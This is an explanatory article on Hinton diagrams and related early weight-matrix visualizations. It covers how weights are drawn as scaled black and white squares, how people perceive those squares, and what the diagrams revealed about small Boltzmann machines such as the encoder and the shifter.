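# Hinton diagrams and early visualizations of trained weight matrices

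## Weights, hidden units and why researchers began to draw them

A Hinton diagram shows the connection strengths inside an artificial neural network as a grid of black and white squares, one per connection. The area of each square shows the connection's strength and the colour shows its sign. The diagrams are named after the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whose papers from the 1980s, most of them written with colleagues, contain many of the early examples. Researchers developed a related kind of picture alongside these diagrams. When a network's inputs formed an image, or a sound split up by time and frequency, they could arrange the connection strengths in the same layout as the inputs and view them as a picture.

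Researchers drew both for much the same reason. They had trained a network that worked, but they could not tell from its behaviour alone how it worked. The explanation had to be in the connection strengths, and there were too many of those to read.

### What one unit computes

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each unit has an activity, a number that it sends along its outgoing connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets the strength and sign of one unit's influence on another. If the weight is positive, which writers of the period call excitatory, activity in the first unit pushes the second towards being active, and if it is negative, or inhibitory, that activity holds the second unit back.

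A unit arrives at its own activity in two steps. It multiplies each incoming activity by the weight on that connection and adds the products to a constant, its bias; the sum is the unit's total input. It then passes the total input through a squashing function, a curve that turns any number, however large, into one between fixed limits. In the typical form that Hinton (1989), in *Connectionist Learning Procedures*, set out for a survey of the field, the two steps for a unit j are

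xⱼ = bⱼ + Σᵢ wⱼᵢ yᵢ  and then  yⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−xⱼ))

where yᵢ is the activity of the sending unit i, wⱼᵢ is the weight on the connection from i to j, bⱼ is the bias and xⱼ is the total input. The second expression is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve. It gives 0.5 when the total input is 0, and it creeps towards 1 or 0 as the total input becomes strongly positive or strongly negative.

Suppose a unit has three inputs with weights of 2, −3 and 0.5, and a bias of −0.5. If the first and third inputs are on (activity 1) and the second is off (activity 0), the total input is 2 + 0 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, and the unit's activity is about 0.88. If the second input is also on, the total input drops to −1 and the activity to about 0.27. The weight of −3 affects the total only when its input is on. When all three inputs are off, only the bias remains, and the activity is about 0.38.

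Some papers use a threshold, which is the bias with its sign reversed. As Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) explain in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, giving every unit an extra input that is always 1 turns the bias into the weight on that input. Most of these papers also use this trick, which lets training adjust the bias, and researchers draw it, like any other weight.

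### Layers and the weight matrix

The most common arrangement has three groups of units, called layers. Input units hold the raw data, for example with one unit for each pixel of an image, and output units hold the answer. Hidden units are between the input and output units. More complex networks have several hidden layers.

The weights between two groups of units can be written as a table, the weight matrix, with one row for each receiving unit and one column for each sending unit. Each row therefore lists a unit's input weights, and each column lists a unit's output weights. In *Parallel Distributed Processing*, a two-volume collection of work by their research group, Rumelhart and McClelland (1986) print such a matrix for a network of eight units. A +6 in the row for unit 2 and the column for unit 8 means that unit 8 strongly excites unit 2, and a zero means that the two have no direct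 connection. Beside the matrix, the book shows the same network as a wiring diagram, with an open disc on the line for each positive weight and a filled disc for each negative one. Larger discs mark stronger connections. The lines are tangled even with eight units, and according to the caption, "network drawings are difficult to work with" and the chapter will often use the matrix alone.

Networks have hidden units because many tasks are impossible without them. One such task, for a network with two inputs, is to turn the output on when exactly one input is on. Direct weights from the inputs to the output can't do this alone, because if either input is enough to turn the output on, both together are more than enough. The same book shows a trained network that does it with one hidden unit. Both inputs have weights of −6.4 to the hidden unit, whose bias is positive, so it comes on only when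 neither input is on. It then shuts off the output through a weight of −9.4. Each input also has a direct weight of −4.2 to the output, so the two together shut it off but one alone does not. The output is therefore on only when exactly one input is on. The book's diagram has the numbers written on the arrows, which is enough for a reader to follow five weights and two biases.

### Training the hidden units

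For a long time nobody had a good way of training hidden units. Older learning rules, such as the one for the perceptron, a trainable network of the 1960s, worked only if the desired state of every unit was known in advance. Perceptrons did have an intermediate layer of feature analysers, but the experimenter fixed their input weights by hand, so Rumelhart and colleagues did not count them as true hidden units. When hidden units have no desired states, it is hard to tell which weights caused a wrong answer. Two methods of the mid-1980s solved this problem, and the early displays come from networks trained by one or the other.

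Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski (1985), in *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines*, described a network whose units are either on or off. Units switch at random, and the probability that a unit is on rises with its total input along the same S-shaped curve as before. A parameter called the temperature sets the amount of randomness. The weights are symmetric, so a single number serves for both directions between two units. Training alternates between holding the visible units (the inputs and outputs) in the states of a training example while the hidden units settle, and letting every unit run freely. The program estimates how often each pair of connected units is on together under each condition. It raises the weight between them if they coincide more often with the examples in place, and lowers it if they coincide more often in free running. Over many rounds the machine comes to produce,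 on its own, patterns with the statistics of the examples. The rule uses only the behaviour of the two units at either end of the connection, but the network has to settle afresh many times, and Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski admitted that the method was very slow.

Back-propagation works on layered networks with smooth squashing functions such as the logistic function. A forward pass computes the activities layer by layer, from inputs to outputs, and the program measures the error between the actual and desired outputs. A backward pass then works from the outputs toward the inputs, computing how the error would change if each weight changed slightly. Each weight moves a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and the cycle repeats over the training examples, often for a thousand sweeps or more. Hinton (1992) pointed out in *How Neural Networks Learn from Experience*, published in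 *Scientific American*, that nudging each weight in turn and watching the error would give the same information but take a separate trial for every weight. He credited the method to Paul Werbos, then a doctoral student at Harvard, around 1974, and its wide adoption to the work Hinton published with Rumelhart and Williams in 1986.

### A table of signed numbers

With both methods, users specified the inputs and the desired outputs, and each hidden unit acquired a role during training that no one had assigned to it. Rumelhart and colleagues wrote that a learning procedure must determine when the hidden units should be active, and that this "amounts to deciding what these units should represent." In the longer account of back-propagation in Rumelhart and McClelland's collection, the same three researchers wrote that they could not yet definitively answer what kinds of internal representation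 such systems create.

Researchers also could not have worked out the hidden units' roles from the task alone. Hinton and Sejnowski counted six different ways for a Boltzmann machine with one hidden unit to use that unit, even on the either-or problem above. Hinton wrote that larger networks typically have a very large number of qualitatively different perfect solutions. Training starts from small random weights, because hidden units that began with identical weights would receive identical corrections and never come to differ. Each unit's role therefore depends in part on its random starting weights, and researchers can identify it only by inspecting the network after training.

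Researchers look for what a network has learned in its weights, which stay the same from one input to the next while the activities change. In a very small network, they can read the weights directly as numbers. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network with two hidden units to detect whether a row of six on-or-off inputs is symmetrical about its middle. After 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible inputs, the weights into the first hidden unit were 14.2, −3.6, 7.2, −7.2, 3.6 and −14.2. The weights on mirror-image inputs are equal and opposite, so a symmetrical pattern adds up to zero. Their sizes are roughly in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, so no asymmetrical pattern can also add up to zero. The second hidden unit has the same weights with the signs reversed, to within rounding error. Whenever a pattern is asymmetrical, one of the two units comes on and shuts off the output.

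The same authors also trained a network, still small by the standards of the time, on family relationships. It had to learn facts about 24 people in two families, one English and one Italian. Given a person and one of 12 relationships, such as "aunt", it had to turn on the output unit for the right relative. The input layer has 24 units for people and 12 for relationships. Each group feeds its own set of 6 hidden units, through 24 × 6 = 144 weights for people and 12 × 6 = 72 for relationships. Those 12 hidden units feed a central layer of 12 (144 weights), which feeds a layer of 6 (72), which feeds the 24 outputs (144). The network has 576 weights in total, plus 54 biases, one for each unit above the inputs.

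The block of weights for people alone, printed as signed decimals, is a table of 6 rows and 24 columns. To work out what one hidden unit does, a reader has to scan a row of 24 numbers and notice which are large, which are negative, and whether the pattern follows anything about the people. The numbers that need comparing may be far apart. If the table lists the English family first, each English person is twelve columns away from the Italian in the same position in the other tree. A pattern across that distance is easy to miss in digits, and the reader also has to compare the row with five others.

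The network was at the small end of the range. The counts below are calculated from the layer sizes and exclude biases.

| Task | Described by | Units | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect whether exactly one of two inputs is on | Rumelhart and McClelland | 2 input, 1 hidden, 1 output | 5 |
| Detect mirror symmetry | Rumelhart and colleagues | 6 input, 2 hidden, 1 output | 14 |
| Pass one of four signals through a two-unit bottleneck (Boltzmann machine) | Ackley and colleagues | 8 visible, 2 hidden | 28 |
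| Complete family relationships | Rumelhart and colleagues | 36 input, 30 hidden, 24 output | 576 |
| Recognise handwritten digits | Hinton | 256 input, 9 hidden, 10 output | 2,394 |
| Turn English text into speech sounds | Hinton | 203 input, 80 hidden, 26 output | 18,320 |

Hinton gives a total of 18,629 connections for a network that Sejnowski and Rosenberg built. That is 309 more than the number of connections between units, and the network has exactly 309 units, which suggests that the total includes one bias per unit. At 500 numbers to a page, the full list would fill about 37 pages.

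Mozer and Smolensky proposed training a network with plenty of hidden units and then removing the irrelevant ones, partly so that a person could understand what was left as a small number of rules "instead of an enormous number of parameters". They thought that one might prefer a simple network that was right 95% of the time to a complex one that was always right when the aim was understanding. Drawing the weights required less sacrifice because the network could stay as it was, although Rumelhart and colleagues did adjust the training of their family network to make its weights easier to interpret. They added weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step.

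Interest in hidden units extended beyond specialists. *What's hidden in the hidden units?* (Touretzky and Pomerleau, 1989) appeared in the August 1989 issue of *BYTE*, a general computing magazine. Some of the interest came from psychology and neuroscience. Many of the people in Rumelhart and McClelland's group were psychologists, and a network that performed well by unknown means was of limited use to them as a theory of the mind. In neuroscience, as Hinton recounts, Richard Andersen and David Zipser trained a network on visual stimuli and found that its hidden units responded much as certain neurons in the cortex do.

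### Squares and pictures

The drawings fall into two groups. In the first, called Hinton diagrams, each weight is a black or white square whose area shows its magnitude. This works for any weight matrix because each unit only needs a place in the grid. The people in the family network, for example, have no natural order, so the researcher chooses one. Ackley and colleagues used squares for their Boltzmann machine, and Rumelhart and colleagues used them for the block of 144 weights described above.

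The second family, weight images, depends on inputs that have a spatial layout. In Hinton's digit recogniser, each of the 256 input units registers ink in one small area of the page. Placing each of a hidden unit's 256 input weights at the position of the corresponding area produces a picture laid out like the digit image, with regions of positive and negative weight. The same approach works for sound when a spectrogram represents it as a grid of "pixels", with time along one side and frequency along the other. Plaut and Hinton (1987) trained a network to tell apart noisy patterns resembling formants, the bands of strong frequencies that distinguish one vowel from another, and the units in its intermediate layers became detectors for useful features of the sound.

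The families overlap, because a researcher can arrange squares in the layout of the inputs. Hinton and Sejnowski did so for a Boltzmann machine that tested whether the second of two rows of eight on-or-off units was a shifted copy of the first. Each of its 24 hidden units had 16 weights to those rows. The drawing shows these weights as two rows of eight squares, with the weight to each position in the first row directly above the weight to the same position in the second.

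## How a Hinton diagram turns numbers into squares

*Learning Semantic Features* (Hinton and Sejnowski, 1984) contains a Hinton diagram, from before the diagrams had a name, that shows what a small Boltzmann machine had learned about an invented world. In this world, objects always come in pairs. The first is one of eight objects lettered A to H, and the second is one of another eight lettered S to Z. Nine times out of ten, the second object is S, T, U or V if the first is A, B, C or D, and W, X, Y or Z if the first is E, F, G or H.

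A list of all 64 pairs with their probabilities would describe this world completely. Hinton and Sejnowski wanted the network to find a shorter description, which needs only the two halves of each set and the rule that links them. Finding the halves is hard because eight objects have 2⁸ = 256 subsets, and the first objects alone don't show which subset is right, since all eight occur equally often and none resembles another. A division of the first set is useful only for what it predicts about the second, and the network has to learn how to divide the second set at the same time.

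The network has one hidden unit and eight object units for each slot of the pair. Exactly one object unit per slot is on at a time. All weights started at zero. After the network had seen 5,000 pairs, one hidden unit detected whether the first object was in {A, B, C, D}, the other detected whether the second was in {W, X, Y, Z}, and the weight between them was negative. That is enough to express the rule. An A turns on the first hidden unit, which keeps the second off and so makes W, X, Y and Z unlikely. An E leaves the first hidden unit off, so the second can turn on.

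### A map of the network inside each unit

In the 1984 figure, each of the 18 units appears as a grey region shaped like an H, and the regions together form a larger H. The two groups of eight are the uprights and the two hidden units are the crossbar. Each region is a small map of the whole network. To look up the weight between two units, a reader finds the first unit's region and looks inside it at the position the second unit occupies in the whole figure. A white rectangle there means a positive weight, a black one means a negative weight, and the rectangle's size shows the magnitude. Ackley and colleagues used the same scheme a year later for their bottleneck network, whose regions are shaped like an I, and called it "a recursive notation".

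Because the weights of a Boltzmann machine are symmetric, each connection appears twice, once in the region of each unit that it joins. Units never connect to themselves, so one place in every region has no connection to show. Hinton and Sejnowski put the unit's threshold there and drew positive thresholds in black, the colour they used for negative weights. A positive threshold makes a unit harder to turn on, as negative weights from active units do. Ackley and colleagues used that place for the bias, which is the threshold with its sign reversed, so black has the same effect in both figures.

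Parts of the figure are easy to read even without knowing which object is which. Within each group of eight, the units have learned to inhibit each other, which keeps more than one object from being on at a time. The regions of the left-hand units are blank on their right-hand side because the two groups of eight have no direct connections. Any information the first object gives about the second has to pass through the crossbar. The blanks are ambiguous, though, because a connection whose weight was still zero would leave the same empty grey as a missing connection. The reader needs the caption to tell which it is.

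### Dates and a name

The evidence does not settle whether the drawing in *Learning Semantic Features* was the first of its kind. Carnegie-Mellon University issued two consecutively numbered technical reports on Boltzmann machines in 1984. The first, by Hinton, Sejnowski and Ackley, is dated May. The second, Derthick's *Variations on the Boltzmann Machine Learning Algorithm*, is dated August and cites the May report throughout. Hinton and Sejnowski's paper also cites the May report. Derthick printed his weights as numbers, which was reasonable because his test network had only four units in a row. Its table of four biases and three connection weights, ranging from −18.9 to 16.7, is quick to read. The squares may have appeared before *Learning Semantic Features*, either in the May report or in unpublished plots. The record shows only that the display existed by 1984.

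According to *Why Hinton Diagrams?*, from the documentation of the R plotting package gghinton, Hinton introduced the diagrams as a practical debugging tool. That may be right, but the documentation cites no source for this, and the 1984 figure presents a finished network to readers.

Neither the 1984 nor the 1985 caption names the display, but a name was in use by 1989, when Wejchert and Tesauro of IBM wrote of "Hinton diagrams" in *Neural Network Visualization* while explaining why they wanted a display that followed the network's wiring more closely. They put the phrase in quotation marks, which suggests that it was already circulating but was not yet a standard term. They cited the first volume of Rumelhart and McClelland's *Parallel Distributed Processing* rather than the Boltzmann papers. *Geoffrey E. Hinton's Publications* lists Hinton as a co-author of five of the book's chapters,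 including those on Boltzmann machines and back-propagation, which would explain why its readers attached his name to the drawings. In 1994 Bremner, Gotts and Denham devoted a journal article to the technique.

### From a weight to a square

The drawing rule is one line of arithmetic. Every weight gets a cell of the same size. The person drawing chooses a value w_max, the magnitude that will just fill a cell, and puts in the middle of each cell a square with

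side = √(|w| / w_max)

measured in cell widths. The square is white if w is positive and black if it is negative. The ground is grey, so both colours stand out against it and a weight near zero almost disappears. The square root is there because the area of a square is its side multiplied by itself. Taking the root first makes the area equal to |w| / w_max, which is proportional to the magnitude.

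The 1984 and 1985 captions mention only the "size" of each rectangle, which could mean its side or its area. Later programs specify which. In *Hinton diagrams with matplotlib* (Spacek, 2009), a recipe for the Python plotting library, the area is proportional to the magnitude, and the code sets w_max to the largest magnitude in the matrix, rounded up to a power of two.

An example matrix has the four weights −30, 10, 2.5 and −0.5. Ackley and colleagues report −30 for one black square in their figure, and the other three values are made up. The largest magnitude is 30, and the next power of two above that is 32.

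| Weight | Colour | Share of the cell's area | Side, in cell widths |
|---|---|---|---|
| −30 | black | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 10 | white | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| 2.5 | white | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| −0.5 | black | 0.016 | 0.13 |

The largest weight is 60 times the smallest in magnitude, so it is drawn as a square with 60 times the area and about 8 times the side length. If side length were proportional to magnitude instead of its square root, the smallest square would be less than 2% of a cell wide, and the areas would differ by a factor of 3,600.

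Rounding w_max up to a power of two makes drawings easier to compare, because the scale stays the same while the weights change a little. The biggest square always has a side between 0.71 and 1 of a cell's width, so the picture also fills its space reasonably well. If training raises the largest weight from 17 to 31, w_max remains 32 and the square visibly grows. Once the largest weight passes 32, however, w_max jumps to 64 and every square shrinks. For example, the square for an unchanged weight of 10 goes from 0.56 to 0.40 of a cell's width. Fixing w_max by hand is better for a series of drawings, and Spacek's function allows this.

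### Scale, cut-off and order

The value of w_max can be set once for the whole matrix or separately for each unit. With a single value, squares of equal size always represent weights of equal magnitude, but a unit whose weights are all small gets a row of tiny squares. Setting it for each unit makes the pattern within every row visible, but squares in different rows can no longer be compared by size.

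Suppose one unit has input weights of −30 and 10, and another has input weights of 2.5 and −0.5. On the shared scale, the second unit's squares have sides of 0.28 and 0.13. If that unit has its own scale, with w_max = 4, the sides grow to 0.79 and 0.35, and the weight of 2.5 looks larger than the weight of 10 in the row above. Separate scales would also be awkward in the 1984 scheme because each connection appears in two regions, so the same weight would have two different sizes.

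Dividing by w_max also removes the overall scale of the weights, which the reader can recover only if the caption gives a value for at least one square. The scale does not always matter. As Derthick points out, doubling both the temperature and all the weights leaves the behaviour of a Boltzmann machine unchanged. Hinton and Sejnowski's network settled to a final temperature of 1, while Ackley and colleagues collected their statistics at a temperature of 10. A weight of −30 in Ackley and colleagues' network therefore has the same effect as a weight of −3 in Hinton and Sejnowski's, and nothing is lost if the two diagrams show them at similar sizes.

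Some programs also leave out the smallest weights. *Hinton graph of weight matrix*, the help page for the MATLAB function hintonw, gives a default minimum of one hundredth of the largest weight. By the rule above, the square for a weight at that limit is one tenth of a cell wide. A cut-off reduces clutter, but it also hides the difference between a weak connection and none. Spacek's code skips only weights of exactly zero, but it outlines each square in the square's own colour. The outline is thin and has a fixed width, so it enlarges the smallest squares by the greatest proportion.

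Reordering the rows and columns of a Hinton diagram doesn't affect the network, but it can greatly change how the drawing looks. In the paired-objects network, the weights from A, B, C and D to the first hidden unit are similar, so their squares form a block when those letters are side by side. If the letters are shuffled, the same four squares are scattered among the other four. Hinton and Sejnowski knew which letters belonged together because they had built the sets into the examples. A researcher with an unfamiliar task doesn't know the groups in advance, and eight units can be arranged in 40,320 different orders. Hidden units pose the same problem in every network, since their numbering is arbitrary.

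Even the direction of the rows varies between programs. Spacek's code draws each row of the matrix as a row of squares. Matplotlib's gallery example, *Hinton diagrams*, credits its initial idea to David Warde-Farley's contribution to the same collection of recipes, but its code in version 3.0.0 uses the row number as the horizontal position. A matrix with one row per receiving unit is therefore drawn with one column per receiving unit. Given the same matrix, the two programs draw mirror images across the diagonal.

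The gallery code also drops a safeguard in Spacek's code, which keeps a square from growing beyond its cell when the weight is larger than w_max. If w_max is set by hand to 16 in the gallery code, a weight of 30 gets a square 1.37 cells wide, which overlaps its neighbours.

The older programs also differ in their colours. SNNS's *Weight Display*, a page of the 1995 manual for the Stuttgart Neural Network Simulator, describes filled squares for positive weights and empty frames for negative ones. A frame has much less ink than a filled square of the same size, so negative weights probably look weaker than they are.

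| Program | Positive and negative | Magnitude that fills a cell | Peculiarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNNS (black-and-white screens) | filled square, empty frame | set automatically | sending units along the top, receiving units at the sides |
| *Hinton graph of weight matrix* | green and raised, red and sunken | largest in the matrix | default minimum of 1/100 of the largest |
| Spacek | white, black | next power of two | oversized weights stop at a full cell |
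| Matplotlib | white, black | next power of two | rows of the matrix become columns |

Several of the demonstrations that come with these programs plot random numbers. Matplotlib's plots a 20 by 20 matrix of them. Nabney's demonstration for Netlab, a MATLAB toolbox from 1996–2001, draws the weights of an untrained two-layer network. Such pictures are a useful baseline because they show how many apparent clusters and stripes a reader can find in a matrix that has no real structure.

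### Area against colour

A heat map is an alternative in which every cell is the same size and completely filled, and its colour shows the value. SNNS drew squares of varying size on black-and-white screens and a heat map on colour screens, with colours running from bright red for large negative weights through white for zero to bright green for large positive ones. The manual calls the colour version a WV diagram. In both versions, the user could click on a cell to see the weight's value and the two units it connected.

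The gghinton documentation gives three reasons for preferring squares to heat maps. A heat map depends heavily on the choice of palette, and many palettes do not work for colour-blind readers. Weights near zero look alike in a heat map, whatever their sign. Small differences are also hard to judge, and a reader cannot easily tell from colour alone whether 0.35 is more than twice 0.16. The documentation describes comparisons of area as "well-calibrated in human vision", citing a ranking that it attributes to Mackinlay (1986) and to Cleveland and McGill (1984). In its version of the ranking, people read quantities best from position, followed by length, area, angle and colour saturation.

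The claim about calibration is too strong. *Preliminary Research*, a survey for a network-visualization project at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, makes the opposite criticism of Hinton diagrams, that people misjudge area more often than length or angle. The two documents disagree about angle, and Cleveland and McGill's 1984 ranking supports *Preliminary Research*. The ranking puts length and angle together above area, and area above shading and colour saturation. Their experiments that year compared position with length and with angle, so they placed area and colour using theory and earlier work on perception. By this ranking, squares are better than a heat map for reading magnitudes, but it doesn't show that people read squares accurately.

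Psychologists who study how people judge size generally find that judged area grows more slowly than actual area. Textbooks usually summarize this as a power law, in which judged size is proportional to area raised to an exponent of about 0.7. If that holds for the squares in a Hinton diagram, a typical reader would get the documentation's test question wrong. The ratio of 0.35 to 0.16 is 2.19, but the squares would appear to have a ratio of 2.19^0.7, or about 1.7, so the larger weight would seem less than twice the smaller one. The weights of −30 and −0.5 from the example above, which differ by a factor of 60, would appear to differ by a factor of about 18. A reader who compares the sides of those squares instead of their areas would see a ratio of only about 8.

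Colour may also distort the comparison. A white shape on a dark background tends to look larger than a black shape of the same size on a light background, an effect known as the irradiation illusion. In a Hinton diagram, this would make positive weights look larger than negative weights of the same magnitude. The illusion would matter most when the reader needs to see that two weights are equal and opposite, as with pairs like 7.2 and −7.2 in the mirror-symmetry detector. It may be weaker in a Hinton diagram, however, because the white and black squares share the same grey background.

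These errors do little harm when the diagrams are used, as they most often were, to judge which weights are large, which are negative, and whether two rows have the same pattern. The errors matter when an argument depends on a ratio, and then the numbers are a better guide than squares or colours.

Matrix size is a firmer limit. The gghinton documentation suggests that squares lose their advantage above about 50 by 50. The SNNS window opened at 400 by 400 pixels, so 50 columns would leave 8 pixels for each cell, and any weight smaller than 1/64 of w_max would have a square less than a pixel wide. The text-to-speech network described by Hinton, with 203 inputs and 80 hidden units, would have fewer than 2 pixels per column. A square could then be one or two pixels wide or absent, while a coloured cell could still take many shades. SNNS let the user scroll through large networks, which kept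 the squares legible but hid most of the matrix. The networks of the mid-1980s seldom ran into this limit. The people block of the family-relationships network has 24 columns, so each of its cells would be 16 pixels wide in the same window.

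## What the squares showed in small trained networks

Most networks small enough to draw legibly were trained on invented tasks, and their designers knew before training what a good solution would look like. Ackley and colleagues trained their Boltzmann machine on a bottleneck task they called the encoder problem, which they chose because its best solution is clear but hard to find. A reader can therefore check the squares against a known answer.

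### The encoder: inhibition, then codes, then clashes

The encoder in their drawings has two groups of four visible units, linked only through two hidden units. In each of the four training examples, one unit in the first group and its counterpart in the second are on, and the other six are off. Each hidden unit is either on or off, so the pair has four joint states. To solve the task, the network has to give each example its own state, called its code, and both groups have to use the same codes. All weights start at zero, so the starting point doesn't favour any assignment of codes.

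In each learning cycle, the program let the network settle twice with each example held in place and eight times with no example. It then changed every weight by 2, up or down according to the Boltzmann machine learning rule. The program also added noise to the examples, switching each on unit off with probability 0.15 and each off unit on with probability 0.05. Without this noise, many patterns would never occur, and giving them zero probability would require infinitely large weights.

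Ackley and colleagues drew one network after 4, 60 and 120 cycles. Most of the weights in the first drawing are negative because of the training rule. With all weights at zero, every unit in the free-running network is on half the time, so any two units are on together a quarter of the time. In the corrupted examples, two units of the same group are on together only about 2% of the time, and a visible unit and a hidden unit 12.5% of the time. Both figures are below a quarter, so the first step lowers every weight. The units in each group soon inhibit each other enough that only one is normally on, which reduces the likely visible patterns from 2⁸ = 256 to 4 × 4 = 16. The hidden units are needed only to reduce these 16 to the 4 patterns in the examples.

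At 60 cycles, the hidden units have begun to carry codes. Each has a sizeable weight to every visible unit, and its weights to corresponding units in the two groups have the same sign and roughly the same size. The colours of the squares alone show the codes, so a visible unit with a black square for the first hidden unit and a white square for the second has the code off–on. The first and fourth units of each group both have that code, so the network cannot yet distinguish their two examples.

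The weights within each group remove the clash. When the network runs freely and the hidden units are in the off–on state, they tend to turn on both the first and the fourth unit. These two units are on together far more often than in the examples, so the program keeps lowering the weight between them. The two units come to inhibit each other strongly, and their codes diverge. Ackley and colleagues compare this to a competition for territory.

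The same process explains why the negative weights within a group differ in size in the drawing at 120 cycles, when all four codes are in use. Visible units with similar codes inhibit each other most. Units with opposite codes need less direct inhibition, because any hidden state that turns one of them on turns the other off. With two hidden units, each code differs from two of the others in one place and from the third in both, so four of the six connections within a group should be strongly negative and two less so. The caption gives only one weight, −30, between the first and fourth units of the first group, the pair that had clashed at 60 cycles. Weights changed by 2 per step, so the program must have lowered that weight in 15 more cycles than it raised it.

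The biases fit this reading too. One code has both hidden units off, so the visible units that use it get no support from the hidden units. These are the second unit in each group, and both have a positive bias that makes up for the missing support.

### How typical the drawn network was

The three drawings show a single network, the 4-2-4 encoder; Ackley and colleagues named each network by its layer sizes. The drawings cannot show whether that network is typical, but Ackley and colleagues counted outcomes over many runs and wrote that the same three phases appeared largely regardless of the training settings.

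| Encoder | Runs | Outcome | Median learning cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-2-4 | 250 | four different codes every time | 110 (longest 1,810) |
| 4-3-4 | 200 | four well-spaced codes every time | 270 (longest 1,090) |
| 8-3-8 | 20, of 4,000 cycles each | all eight codes in 16 runs, seven in the other 4 | 1,570 for eight codes, 210 for seven |

The 4-2-4 drawings stop at 120 cycles, close to the median learning time. The 4-3-4 encoder has one more hidden unit than it needs. It quickly found four different codes, then kept changing them until every two differed in at least two places, so a single hidden unit in the wrong state could not turn one code into another. The 8-3-8 encoder took a long time to find the eighth code because solutions that use only seven are much more common than full solutions and almost as good.

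cybertronai's *Hinton Problems* (2026), a public collection of 53 re-implementations of experiments from Hinton's papers, provides a partial check. Its 8-3-8 encoder also found all eight codes in 16 of 20 runs. The exact match means less than it seems to, since 16 successes in 20 are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 56% to 94%. Its 4-3-4 encoder reached well-spaced codes in only 60% of 30 runs, where Ackley and colleagues reported that theirs always did. The collection counts this as a successful reproduction.

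The collection has other limits as evidence. Its purpose is to supply baselines for measuring how much data each algorithm moves in memory, and its verdicts are self-assessed. Most entries also list "agent end-to-end time from spec read to branch pushed", which suggests that AI coding agents wrote much of the code.

Ackley and colleagues also trained a 40-10-40 encoder, but they printed a graph of its accuracy instead of a diagram of its weights. A diagram like those of the smaller networks would have needed 90 regions with 90 positions each. They trained the network in the order that the smaller diagrams had shown. They left the hidden units disconnected for the first 300 cycles so that each group of 40 units could develop its inhibition, then connected them. The network eventually completed 98.6% of patterns correctly.

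Ackley and colleagues used a number instead of a picture to check whether the network's codes were well separated. Each visible unit had ten weights to the hidden units, and the cosine of the angle between two such lists measures how alike they are, with 1 meaning that the weights are in the same proportions. No two units in the same group had a cosine above 0.73. When they randomly rearranged the same weights, many pairs had a cosine of 0.8 or higher, so the separation came from training.

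Readers can work out a Boltzmann machine's codes from the colours of its weights because its units are either on or off. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams used back-propagation to train an 8-3-8 encoder whose units can take any value between 0 and 1, and four of its eight codes had a hidden unit at 0.5. A hidden unit is at 0.5 only if its total input is zero, so the weight from the active input must cancel the bias. A reader who looked only at the colour of that weight would wrongly record the unit as on or off.

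### The shifter

The most informative early drawings came from the shifter, a Boltzmann machine that Hinton and Sejnowski trained to detect shifts between two rows of eight units. The program turns on each unit of the first row with probability 0.3, then copies the pattern into the second row, either unchanged or shifted one place left or right, wrapping around at the ends. Three more visible units stand for "shift left", "no shift" and "shift right", and the network has to turn on the correct one.

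No single input unit indicates the shift, because each one is on 30% of the time whatever the shift is. Direct weights from the inputs to the three output units therefore don't help. The information is in combinations of a unit in the first row with a unit in the second, and the network has 24 hidden units to detect them.

The drawing has one block for each hidden unit. The top line of a block has one square for the threshold and three for the weights to the output units. The two rows below it show the input weights, eight in each row. Each block has 20 squares, and the whole drawing has 480. This layout lets a reader identify the kind of shift from the relative positions of the white squares. A pair of white squares one directly above the other matches an unshifted copy. If the lower square is one place to the right, the pair matches a right shift, and if it is one place to the left, a left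 shift.

The block at the top left is the easiest to read. Its large positive weights go to the fourth unit of the first row and the fifth unit of the second, and its output weights favour "shift right". Hinton and Sejnowski describe this as voting for a right shift, which fits because a right shift copies the fourth unit into the fifth place.

Taken alone, though, this pair is weak evidence. If the row has moved right, the two units are copies of each other, so both are on with probability 0.3. Otherwise they are independent, and both are on with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. When the three shifts are equally likely beforehand, the probability of a right shift given that both units are on is

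0.3 / (0.3 + 0.09 + 0.09) = 0.625.

The unit's negative weights improve on this. Hinton and Sejnowski interpret them as making the unit less likely to turn on when something else could explain why the two inputs that excite it most are active. The fifth unit of the second row copies the fourth, fifth or sixth unit of the first row, depending on the shift. If the copy is on and the fifth and sixth units of the first row are off, only a right shift is possible.

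### Two negative weights with positive neighbours

A unit that detects "no shift" could use two positive weights, one directly above the other, but its evidence would be just as weak, at 0.625. Several of the no-shift detectors in the drawing instead have negative weights to the same position in both rows and positive weights to the positions on either side.

This arrangement works by ruling out the alternatives. Suppose both neighbours in the first row are on and the unit between them in the second row is off. A right shift would have copied the left neighbour into the middle, and a left shift would have copied the right neighbour there, so the middle unit would be on after either shift. Since it is off, the probability of "no shift" is 1.

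The six weights are also good at picking out this case. As an example, the four neighbours could each have a weight of 2 and the two middle positions a weight of −3, which are made-up values with the same signs as in the drawing. If the first row is on–off–on and there is no shift, the second row is the same, and the weighted inputs add up to 4 × 2 = 8. Every other input, shifted or not, gives at most 4, so a threshold of about 6 would make the unit a nearly perfect detector.

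The on–off–on detector seldom comes on, because its pattern occurs at a given position in only 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 6.3% of unshifted inputs. Eight such detectors, one at each position, would still miss about 62% of unshifted inputs. The simple pair comes on for 30% of unshifted inputs, but also for 9% of shifted ones. A network with few hidden units has to trade certainty against coverage, and the drawing shows that training produced more than one type of detector.

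Detectors of the same type also recur at different positions. The hidden units have no connections to each other, so they cannot push each other apart directly, as the visible units of the encoder do, but the training rule separates them indirectly. Once one unit accounts for a combination of inputs at some position, the free-running network produces that combination about as often as it occurs in the examples, which leaves little difference to drive another unit towards it.

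Five of the 24 hidden units seemed to do very little. They were easy to spot because weight decay had shrunk their weights towards zero during training. Someone could have tested whether the network needed them by removing them and measuring the accuracy again, as in Mozer and Smolensky's pruning method.

### What the accuracy adds to the drawing

After 9,000 learning sweeps, the network was far from perfect, and its accuracy depended on how many units in the first row were on. The shares of training examples below are calculated from the 0.3 probability.

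| Active units in the first row | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 71% | 81% | 86% | 89% | 82% | 66% |
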